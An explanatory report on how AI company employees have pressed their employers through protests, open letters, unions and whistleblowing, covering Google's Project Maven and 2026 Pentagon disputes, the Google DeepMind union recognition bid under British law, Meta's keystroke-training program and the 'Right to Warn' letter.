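# Organizing by AI company employees as a constraint on AI development

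## Google's military AI contracts: the 2018 Project Maven protest and its 2026 repeat

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models and are known in the field as frontier labs. Since at least 2018, employees of AI companies have tried to limit what their employers build and sell by signing petitions and open letters, refusing assignments, resigning in protest and forming unions. This report uses "insider action" to mean collective pressure on an AI company by its own staff.

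Employees can press an AI company to restrict the use of its models by ruling out certain customers or purposes, such as autonomous weapons. They can also press it to hold back the release of a model it has already built, or to slow the pace at which it trains more capable ones. Winning one of these demands does not secure the others. A company can turn down every military contract and still train its next model as fast as it can buy chips, and a company that withholds a model from the public can keep using it internally.

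The best-known disputes are about how AI is used, and two of the largest took place at Google. Its employees opposed one Pentagon contract, Project Maven, in 2018 and another in 2026. They won the first dispute, at least over the contract itself, but lost the second.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning to drone surveillance. The Pentagon had 1,100 drones collecting vast amounts of imagery and wanted software to label buildings and other objects automatically, so that analysts could find targets for strikes against the Islamic State. Google won an 18-month contract that September. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company hid its role behind a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal.

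Google's sales staff expected Maven to grow well beyond a pilot project. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails from one of them, who put Google's share at $15 million over the 18 months and expected the program's budget to reach $250 million a year. She also tied the project to the Pentagon's coming move to cloud computing, apparently a reference to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The terms allowed press releases only if both sides agreed. In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues about what would happen if the press decided that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

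Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until February 2018, five months after it was signed, when questions began to circulate on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March. Nine cloud engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everybody else's and that Google needed for sensitive military work. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, agreed to postpone the feature. The nine had little technical leverage, since the air gap was not hard to build and Google could easily have assigned other engineers to it, but current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal was a catalyst for the wider protest.

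Google employees protested Project Maven in a 2018 letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures on April 4, and by the start of June there were over 4,000, roughly 5 percent of full-time staff. About a dozen employees had resigned by then, and more than 700 academics had signed their own letter.

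Management made its own position worse. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff the contract was worth only $9 million. After leaks showed otherwise, she admitted in an internal email that she "did not always have accurate information" and that she had put off correcting the figure because she feared the correction would leak too.

On June 1, 2018, Greene told her division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a contract it might well have lost anyway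 because it lacked security certifications that Amazon and Microsoft held.

The employees got less than they asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract, but it kept working on the project until the contract expired in March 2019. They also wanted Google to rule out all warfare technology, but its AI principles still allowed military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the project and run some of the workload on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Google's own ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

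Project Maven continued without Google. The data company Palantir took the lead, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported, and Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. The protest took Google's AI engineers off the program and put a weapons pledge into company policy, but it did not stop the Pentagon from analyzing drone video with AI.

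### How Google went back to military work

The pledge lasted until February 2025, but Google had started rebuilding its defense business well before that. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus with Amazon, a $1.2 billion deal to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) notes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google therefore could not simply have ended Nimbus in response to a protest, even if its management had wanted to. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence.

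Some employees did not believe it. In April 2024, staff organizing as No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees within days and about 50 in total, according to the group.

Google had also made protest harder to organize. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company responded to the episode by cracking down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and the internal social network. Her account appears in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), by a reporter with the same surname.

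Meanwhile, Google's military contracts grew. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On February 4, 2025, it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which justified the change by citing global competition for AI leadership. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini models. By March 2026 Google was supplying Gemini agents for unclassified tasks to a workforce of three million, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

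### The 2026 dispute

The 2026 protest began with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those limits and accept any lawful use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went to court.

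During the standoff, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 from Google. The final total was about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, though the organizers worked for neither company.

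In March, some of the same people went further. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

Google was still negotiating on April 27, when more than 580 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Their argument was based on the air gap, the feature that the nine engineers had declined to build eight years earlier. Classified networks are not connected to outside systems, so Google could not see what anyone did with its models there, and any limit it negotiated would depend on trust. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

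According to one employee, news that Google had signed came out that same night. On May 1 the department named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The letter kept gaining signatures and had about 1,000 a week after Google signed the deal, but it had arrived too late to influence the deal, which was already nearly complete.

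The agreement allows the military to use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". It also states that the technology is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers who have studied the wording think this statement is not legally binding. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told the reporter Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He judged the terms looser than OpenAI's, but cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

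Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and will continue to. Hassabis has maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", and the company says it applies oversight to its public-sector work. It can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have accepted similar terms.

### One researcher's campaign from the inside

The fullest inside account is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. Turner describes how he tried and failed to change the outcome. He had just resigned over the deal when he wrote the essay, and Google's executives have not given their side of the conversations he recounts.

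In January 2026, after federal immigration officers had killed two people, Turner began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began to press the AI companies, he turned to that issue instead. He thought petitions and mass resignations would fail because Google had learned to wait them out. He also thought AI talent was concentrated in a few people, so management could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but perhaps not one irreplaceable person.

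That person was Dean, Google's 30th employee and a co-lead of Gemini. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and DeepMind as an organization had signed it too. Turner read the pledge as a commitment to leave if Google sold its AI to the military without limits. He collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition asking Dean to fight for them, and he helped bring Dean into the court brief.

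He also wrote a 25-page counteroffer on his vacation days. Its contract language ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but permitted uses such as missile defense. It also proposed a review body to advise on contracts. Management could overrule this body, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would list every override. Turner brought the plan to a lunch with Dean on March 17 and proposed that Dean head the new body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who referred him to their subordinates. The subordinates seemed keen but told him to expect an answer in months. Google signed within weeks. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and he left the company on June 9.

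His campaign may have had some effect before it failed. By his account, Pentagon officials grew warier of Google after Dean and others signed the brief, because it reminded them of 2018 and they feared the company would back out again. Turner also reports that Google withdrew from bidding on a separate military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so the company could still refuse some military work.

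Turner's claims about Dean are his least convincing. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal, and he infers that Dean never threatened to leave, since a real threat would have won at least some binding terms. But the Pentagon was insisting on "any lawful use" and had just punished Anthropic for refusing it, so Dean could have threatened to leave without winning any. In Turner's favor, OpenAI's contract, as Bullock reads it, seems to guarantee some limits on domestic surveillance, so Google may have been able to get slightly better terms. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his counteroffer, but argues that Google could then have walked away. Dean had left Google by early August 2026, though no public evidence ties his departure to the Pentagon deal.

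Others left and gave their reasons. A Google director resigned in June, and Collins (2026) took the headline *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* from the director's words. The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October, while other colleagues placed their hopes in a union (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm" and must instead rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

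### Why the first protest worked and the second did not

Secrecy explains little of the difference between the two protests, because Google kept both deals quiet. If anything, employees had better warning in 2026, when they were protesting before the company signed. In 2018, most found out five months after the signing. Google's curbs on internal communication probably did keep participation down in 2026. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some staff had never heard of the letter to Pichai.

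A better candidate explanation is the amount of existing business Google stood to lose, rather than the size of the contract alone. Maven's $15 million was a tiny sum for Google, but its managers expected the contract to lead to far more, and they gave that up too. In 2018 Google was an outsider trying to break into a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. By 2026 it had a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract and millions of military users.

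*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the early successes of AI researchers' activism to a shared culture and to bargaining power, which came from high demand for a small supply of talent. It opens with a quotation from Hassabis, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to go around. Laura Nolan and the anonymous DeepMind researcher both say that layoffs and automation have since weakened employees' bargaining power. That is plausible for ordinary engineers, but it is the testimony of two people whose side lost. Nobody knows whether it is true of the most sought-after researchers, since none of them is known to have publicly threatened to leave before Google signed. The departures on record came afterwards, too late to change the decision.

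The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers both times. Amazon competed for Maven in 2017, and other companies took over the work as soon as Google dropped it. This explains why the Pentagon got what it wanted in both cases, but not why Google gave up the work in 2018 and went ahead in 2026. The difference in 2026 was that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the disputed terms, which gave Google an excuse to accept them and meant that refusing would have left it more isolated.

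Government pressure was the new element in 2026. Google had given up Maven without any known punishment, but now it had just seen the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor for insisting on two limits. Officials' remaining distrust from 2018 may have added to the pressure, since Google had to show that it would not back out again if it wanted the business.

Even so, Pentagon pressure can't be the full explanation, because Google took its cloud contract in 2022 and deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon moved against Anthropic. The evidence best supports the view that management had already decided it wanted military work, and that the treatment of Anthropic then made refusing it riskier. Weaker employee leverage probably contributed too, but nobody can tell how much from two cases that differ in so many ways.

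In 2018, Google could satisfy its employees by letting the Maven contract expire. The April 2026 letter instead asked Pichai to turn down a deal that Google had spent months negotiating, with a customer that had just shown it would penalize companies that refused.

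## Unions at AI companies: the Alphabet Workers Union and the Google DeepMind recognition bid

Google signed its Pentagon deal in April 2026 over the objections of several hundred staff, and it had no obligation to meet with them or even reply. A union gives employees a stronger position because it collects dues, pays officials whose jobs do not depend on the company, and continues after a campaign fails. Its members also have some legal protection. In Britain, as Unite tells Google staff, employees can join a union without informing their manager, and an employer who penalizes or dismisses them for joining breaks the law.

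Employees gain the most when an employer recognizes their union, meaning it accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union bargains for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. An employer can ignore a petition, but it must negotiate with a recognized union on at least some subjects. Google employees in the US have formed a union without recognition, while Google DeepMind staff in London are seeking recognition for theirs.

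### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union with the Communications Workers of America in January 2021, starting with a little over 200 members. The timing fits an account that Emily Mazo, who studies tech labor at Columbia University, gave in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). She said that from about 2014 to 2019, tech workers mostly protested over outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts, and their employers largely ignored them or retaliated. In her account, workers concluded that they and their bosses wanted different things, and they turned to pay, conditions and unions.

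The Alphabet Workers Union is a minority union, which means it organizes and campaigns without majority support or recognition. Google therefore has no duty to bargain with it. A US union normally gets recognition by winning a majority in a bargaining unit. That would be very hard at a company of more than 190,000 employees, and it would leave out the many contractors who work on Google's products but are employed by other firms. A minority union can admit both employees and contractors. By 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union had around 1,400 members, less than 1 percent of the workforce.

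The Alphabet Workers Union's clearest wins have been for contractors. In early 2023, after a campaign by the union, raters employed by an outside firm to judge Google's search results and ads got a raise to at least $14 an hour. That April, YouTube Music contractors in Austin, Texas, employed by the staffing company Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 to unionize. The National Labor Relations Board treated Google as their joint employer and ruled in January 2024 that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain. The contractors lost their jobs the next month, when their contract ended, before any bargaining took place.

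The union is not known to have stopped or changed any AI project. Google gave up Maven two and a half years before the union existed, and the union's main campaign today is about layoffs. On July 16, 2026, members brought Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). It asked Google to guarantee severance, make voluntary exit packages standing policy, and let people take severance as extended paid leave, which would preserve their healthcare and immigration status. The organizers also want Google to scrap its performance review system, which grades employees on a curve. Pichai did not meet them, though they described a productive conversation with a member of his staff.

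The petition drew more than four times as many signatures as the April letter against classified military work had drawn a week after the deal. The comparison is a little unfair, because the job-security campaign had been building since Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023. Still, jobs are evidently the easier cause to organize around. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that the union first wants an understanding with the company about jobs, and "then we can start making more powerful demands."

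### The DeepMind bid

DeepMind staff began organizing in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a DeepMind employee recalls that several hundred colleagues signed a petition against the change and that Google ignored it. The employee also complains that Google had not consulted DeepMind's own safety and responsibility team.

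The bid is a joint effort by two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose tech branch is called United Tech and Allied Workers. They had already tried to win recognition across Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* traces that effort to the 2023 layoffs and to complaints about performance reviews, pay and discipline. The case reached the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the government body that settles recognition disputes, which published an outcome page for it in November 2025. Whatever the CAC decided, Google still had no recognized union in the UK six months later.

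In spring 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, while Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) dates it to April. Many headlines misleadingly called it a vote to unionize. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) has such a headline, but the article makes clear that only CWU members took part. Near-unanimity is not surprising among people who have already joined a union, and the result does not show what the rest of the staff think.

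The unions wrote to management in early May and gave it ten working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks. They sought to represent about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Their main demands were an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries, the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics oversight body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The employee writing in ZNetwork also lists a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

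These demands are mostly about how AI is used, and none is a direct request for Google to hold back a model or slow the training of the next one. However, the organizers proposed "research strikes", which DeepMind staff around the world were considering. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes these as abstaining from work expected to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Strikers would therefore be trying to slow development in order to win limits on use. There is no sign that a research strike has taken place. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October 2026 and had been part of the union effort, said afterwards that she was not claiming a strike was close.

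Google turned down voluntary recognition in a letter on May 19 but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson said the company had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The spokesperson did not mention weapons, ethics boards or the right to refuse work.

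The talks went badly. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that management had left the talks to human resources and labor relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind says it acted in good faith from the outset and listened to staff both for and against a union. On November 12 the two unions applied to the CAC to trigger a ballot.

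The unions have asked for a ballot and will probably get one, but the CAC has not publicly ordered it. In mid-November, Bot Mutiny reported only that the organizers expected a vote in the coming months and that the CAC had yet to decide on the application. No decision is known to have followed. Some reports make the ballot sound closer than it is. For example, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published on December 1, mentions an "upcoming union election" but gives no date.

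### How a British union forces recognition

If a British employer won't recognize a union, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to impose recognition, but it must first make a written request to the employer. If the employer offers to negotiate, as Google did, the two sides have 20 working days for talks and can agree to extend that period, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks fail, the union can go to the CAC.

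The union then needs enough members to get its application accepted. Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026), a law firm's February briefing, puts the threshold at 10 percent of the proposed bargaining unit and says ministers can now cut it to as little as 2 percent. At DeepMind, 10 percent would be 100 to 120 people. The CWU says that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind staff have joined, but reports of the application give no membership figure.

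Until April 6, 2026, the unions would also have had to show at the outset that most of the unit was likely to support recognition, usually with a petition. The government abolished that test a few weeks before the DeepMind letter. Its notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that a union now needs only a majority of the votes cast in the ballot, and no longer needs the support of at least 40 percent of everyone in the unit as well. In a unit of 1,200, the old rule required at least 480 votes in favor, while under the new one the unions could win by 301 votes to 299. The organizers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half of the office will vote anyway. Management could easily dismiss a union that won on a low turnout.

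The two sides can also disagree over who belongs in the bargaining unit. The same CWU branch is in such a dispute on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the two sides could not agree on whether the unit should include managers. The CAC scheduled a hearing for late October. The same dispute could arise at DeepMind. WIRED described the group as roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn counts 1,200 employees in the London office. Who is included could decide a close vote.

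Easier rules do not guarantee that a union will win recognition. On November 26, two weeks after the DeepMind application, British staff at the game developer Rockstar voted against recognizing a union on a turnout of 93.2 percent (Kerr, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, 2026). More than 1,500 people voted, in a workforce not much larger than DeepMind's London office. The process can also be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at a single Apple store in Cambridge, and over a year later the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

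Another union, Prospect, is recruiting at Google under a separate new law. Since October 30, 2026, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to sign up members, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Three days later, Google agreed to let Prospect hold sessions in its UK offices, including its King's Cross headquarters in London, and contact staff online. Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain. According to Stan, Prospect eventually wants recognition, with a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The agreement only lets Prospect recruit, and the union has not yet shown that it can sign up enough members.

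### What winning the ballot would get them

The unions' main legal problem is the short list of subjects on which Google would have to negotiate. Under Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, collective bargaining that the CAC imposes covers only "pay, hours and holidays" unless both sides agree to add other subjects, which they can do before or after the CAC orders recognition. According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that they could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on, and the text of the statute supports that argument.

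The unions know about the problem. Their earlier petition to Google UK staff, Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, asked for bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays, and the campaign's FAQ included the question of whether this is "too limiting".

If the DeepMind staff win recognition, Google would have to negotiate with their unions about salaries, working hours and leave, though it would not have to agree to anything. The unions would also have a role in consultation over health and safety, redundancies and transfers of staff to another employer, which would let them raise the fear of losing jobs to automation. Brightmine's *Statutory trade union recognition (1)* mentions a further duty to consult recognized unions over employee training, which does not cover the training of AI models.

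Google could refuse to discuss the Pentagon and Israeli contracts, the weapons pledge, or the ethics body. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win staff a seat in ethics reviews, decisions about deploying models, or even on Alphabet's board. None of those comes with statutory recognition. Mazo's suggestion to require companies to give elected workers board seats would take new legislation.

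The right to refuse a project is probably the most winnable of the four demands. It looks like an ordinary term of employment, since it concerns what a manager can order a particular person to do, and Google could grant it without canceling a contract. But it also falls outside pay, hours and holidays, so Google would have to agree to it voluntarily. And it might change very little, because a manager could give the work to somebody else, as Google could have done with the air gap in 2018. The right would restrain Google only if so many people, or people so specialized, used it that nobody suitable was left to do the work.

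British law protects strikes over matters such as terms of employment and the allocation of work, so a strike for the right to refuse projects would have a stronger claim to legal protection than one aimed purely at ending a military contract.

Recognition could still help with the demands that Google need not discuss. The unions could accept less on pay in return for a clause on ethics, and they could keep raising the subject at regular meetings. The researcher who spoke to Nolan did not think employees' leverage was very direct, and saw it as coming from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". A union that had won a ballot could probably increase that pressure, but it would do so through publicity and the threat of resignations or strikes, which employees can attempt without recognition.

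### The same line in American law

US employees would face much the same obstacle, although US law requires bargaining over more subjects. Employers must bargain with a recognized union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call the mandatory subjects. The two sides may discuss any other lawful subject, but neither can hold up an agreement by insisting on it.

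The US Supreme Court drew the line between working conditions and management decisions in two cases. In the first, *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its unionized maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court ruled that the company should have bargained with the union first. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but wrote separately that employers have no duty to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as what to invest in.

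*First National Maintenance* (1981) is closer to DeepMind's situation because it concerned whether to keep a customer. A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, such as severance, but not over the decision to drop the client. It also listed "product type and design" among the choices that affect employment only indirectly. On that reasoning, a recognized union at an American lab could not compel talks about selling to the Pentagon or about what a model can do. The Alphabet Workers Union has even less bargaining power, since without recognition it cannot compel talks about wages either.

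### Meta: when employees are the training data

Working conditions and AI development are sometimes hard to separate. In spring 2026 Meta told employees that it would record their computer use, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models under a program called the Model Capability Initiative. On May 12, employees in at least five US offices put up flyers for a petition against the program, and more than 1,600 people had signed by mid-June, according to Bansal. Meta was cutting about 10 percent of its workforce at the same time.

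In June, Meta said employees could pause the data collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. Nobody has shown that the petition caused this small concession, but here staff pressure seems to have slightly changed how a frontier lab gathers training data. Meta's employees had an advantage that DeepMind's lack, because the data came from their own keyboards.

The program also prompted a union drive in London. One employee changed their display name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep", began talking to colleagues, and teamed up with the CWU branch active at DeepMind. Hundreds signed up within weeks. Meta has about 5,000 staff in Britain, so 500 people would be roughly the 10 percent needed to apply to the CAC. The union could still lose a ballot, so the organizer was too optimistic in telling Bansal that they needed only 500 people to win recognition.

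If they won recognition, Meta could still decline to bargain over workplace monitoring, which is not on the British list either. They might do better in the US, where the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1997 that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. A union could argue that the same applies to software that records every keystroke.

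## Employee letters about AI risk, from "Right to Warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

Labor law gives employees no say over whether the AI models they build are dangerous, and those who worry about this have mostly written open letters. "Right to Warn", the best-known early letter, asked AI companies in 2024 to let their staff speak about the risks. "Pacing the Frontier", the largest, asked the US government in July 2026 to help prepare a way to slow AI development, and some of the companies' leaders signed it.

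### "Right to Warn"

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on June 4, 2024, with 13 signers. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The signers were a small minority even at OpenAI, where most of the staff had threatened in November 2023 to quit unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive.

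"Right to Warn" argued that AI companies know things the public doesn't about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, no duty to share it with anyone else, and strong financial reasons to keep quiet. The letter said that until governments oversee these companies properly, hardly anyone besides current and former employees can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let those employees raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

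The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding money or shares that an employee has already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
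3. It will let them raise concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last demand went furthest, but the signers accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. All four demands are about speech, and nothing in the letter would have made a company refuse a customer, hold back a model or slow its training, except indirectly, if an employee's disclosure led to public pressure or regulation.

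The demand about earned shares was aimed at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and told them that if they refused they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That stake could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who helped organize the letter, refused to sign when he left and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat, was embarrassed by it, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

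Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers revealed very little. Kokotajlo made one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also pointed out that the signers could not say more because of the agreements they were protesting.

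That reply is fair as far as facts go. OpenAI had backed down on restricting criticism by former employees, but one who published test results or internal documents could still end up in court. The reply doesn't answer Platformer's other complaint, that letters like this one include little about what safe development would look like in practice, which the signers could have described without revealing any secrets.

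### What followed, and what the letter caused

AI companies did loosen their rules. Anthropic had never made equity conditional on silence, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, but it had included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US. He wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1. Former OpenAI staff have since criticized the industry under their own names. One of them, the safety researcher Steven Adler, called the race toward human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

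California then enacted part of what the signers wanted. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

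SB 53's special protections are much narrower than those the letter requested. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not qualify. They also don't cover people who go to the press, which the signers wanted protected as a last resort.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect AI workers across the country who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public, and employment contracts could not waive those protections. Neither chamber appears to have passed it, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

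Very little of this clearly resulted from the letter. Before it appeared, OpenAI had already dropped its threat over equity, which Vox's reporting explains better, and Anthropic had begun editing its contracts. OpenAI had also announced its anonymous staff hotline in March 2024. California legislators had put whistleblower protections into an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, that February, though the governor vetoed it. Grassley took up OpenAI's agreements after whistleblowers complained about them to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024. The letter may well have kept attention on the subject, and it explained clearly why existing law fell short. But nobody has shown that a company or a legislature would have acted differently without it.

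### DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind's staff were still working under a non-disparagement clause more than two years after "Right to Warn". The clause applied for life, and many had signed it as a condition of employment.

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned on October 20, 2026, spoke to the press anyway. She had first tried to raise her concerns internally. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it on internal channels. She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" because of a policy against aggressive language. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that "being sued by Google is different". She left mainly over military work, but in her farewell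 letter, which Biddle quotes, she also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea".

Other employees were unhappy about the clause too. Dozens of people joined a staff discussion, and some brought up George Orwell's *1984*, according to a November 3 Washington Post report summarized in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate, so it worked even "if it's not enforceable".

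Google probably could not have enforced all of it. British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. But moral criticism of a lawful military contract may not be protected, so Liguori was still taking a risk.

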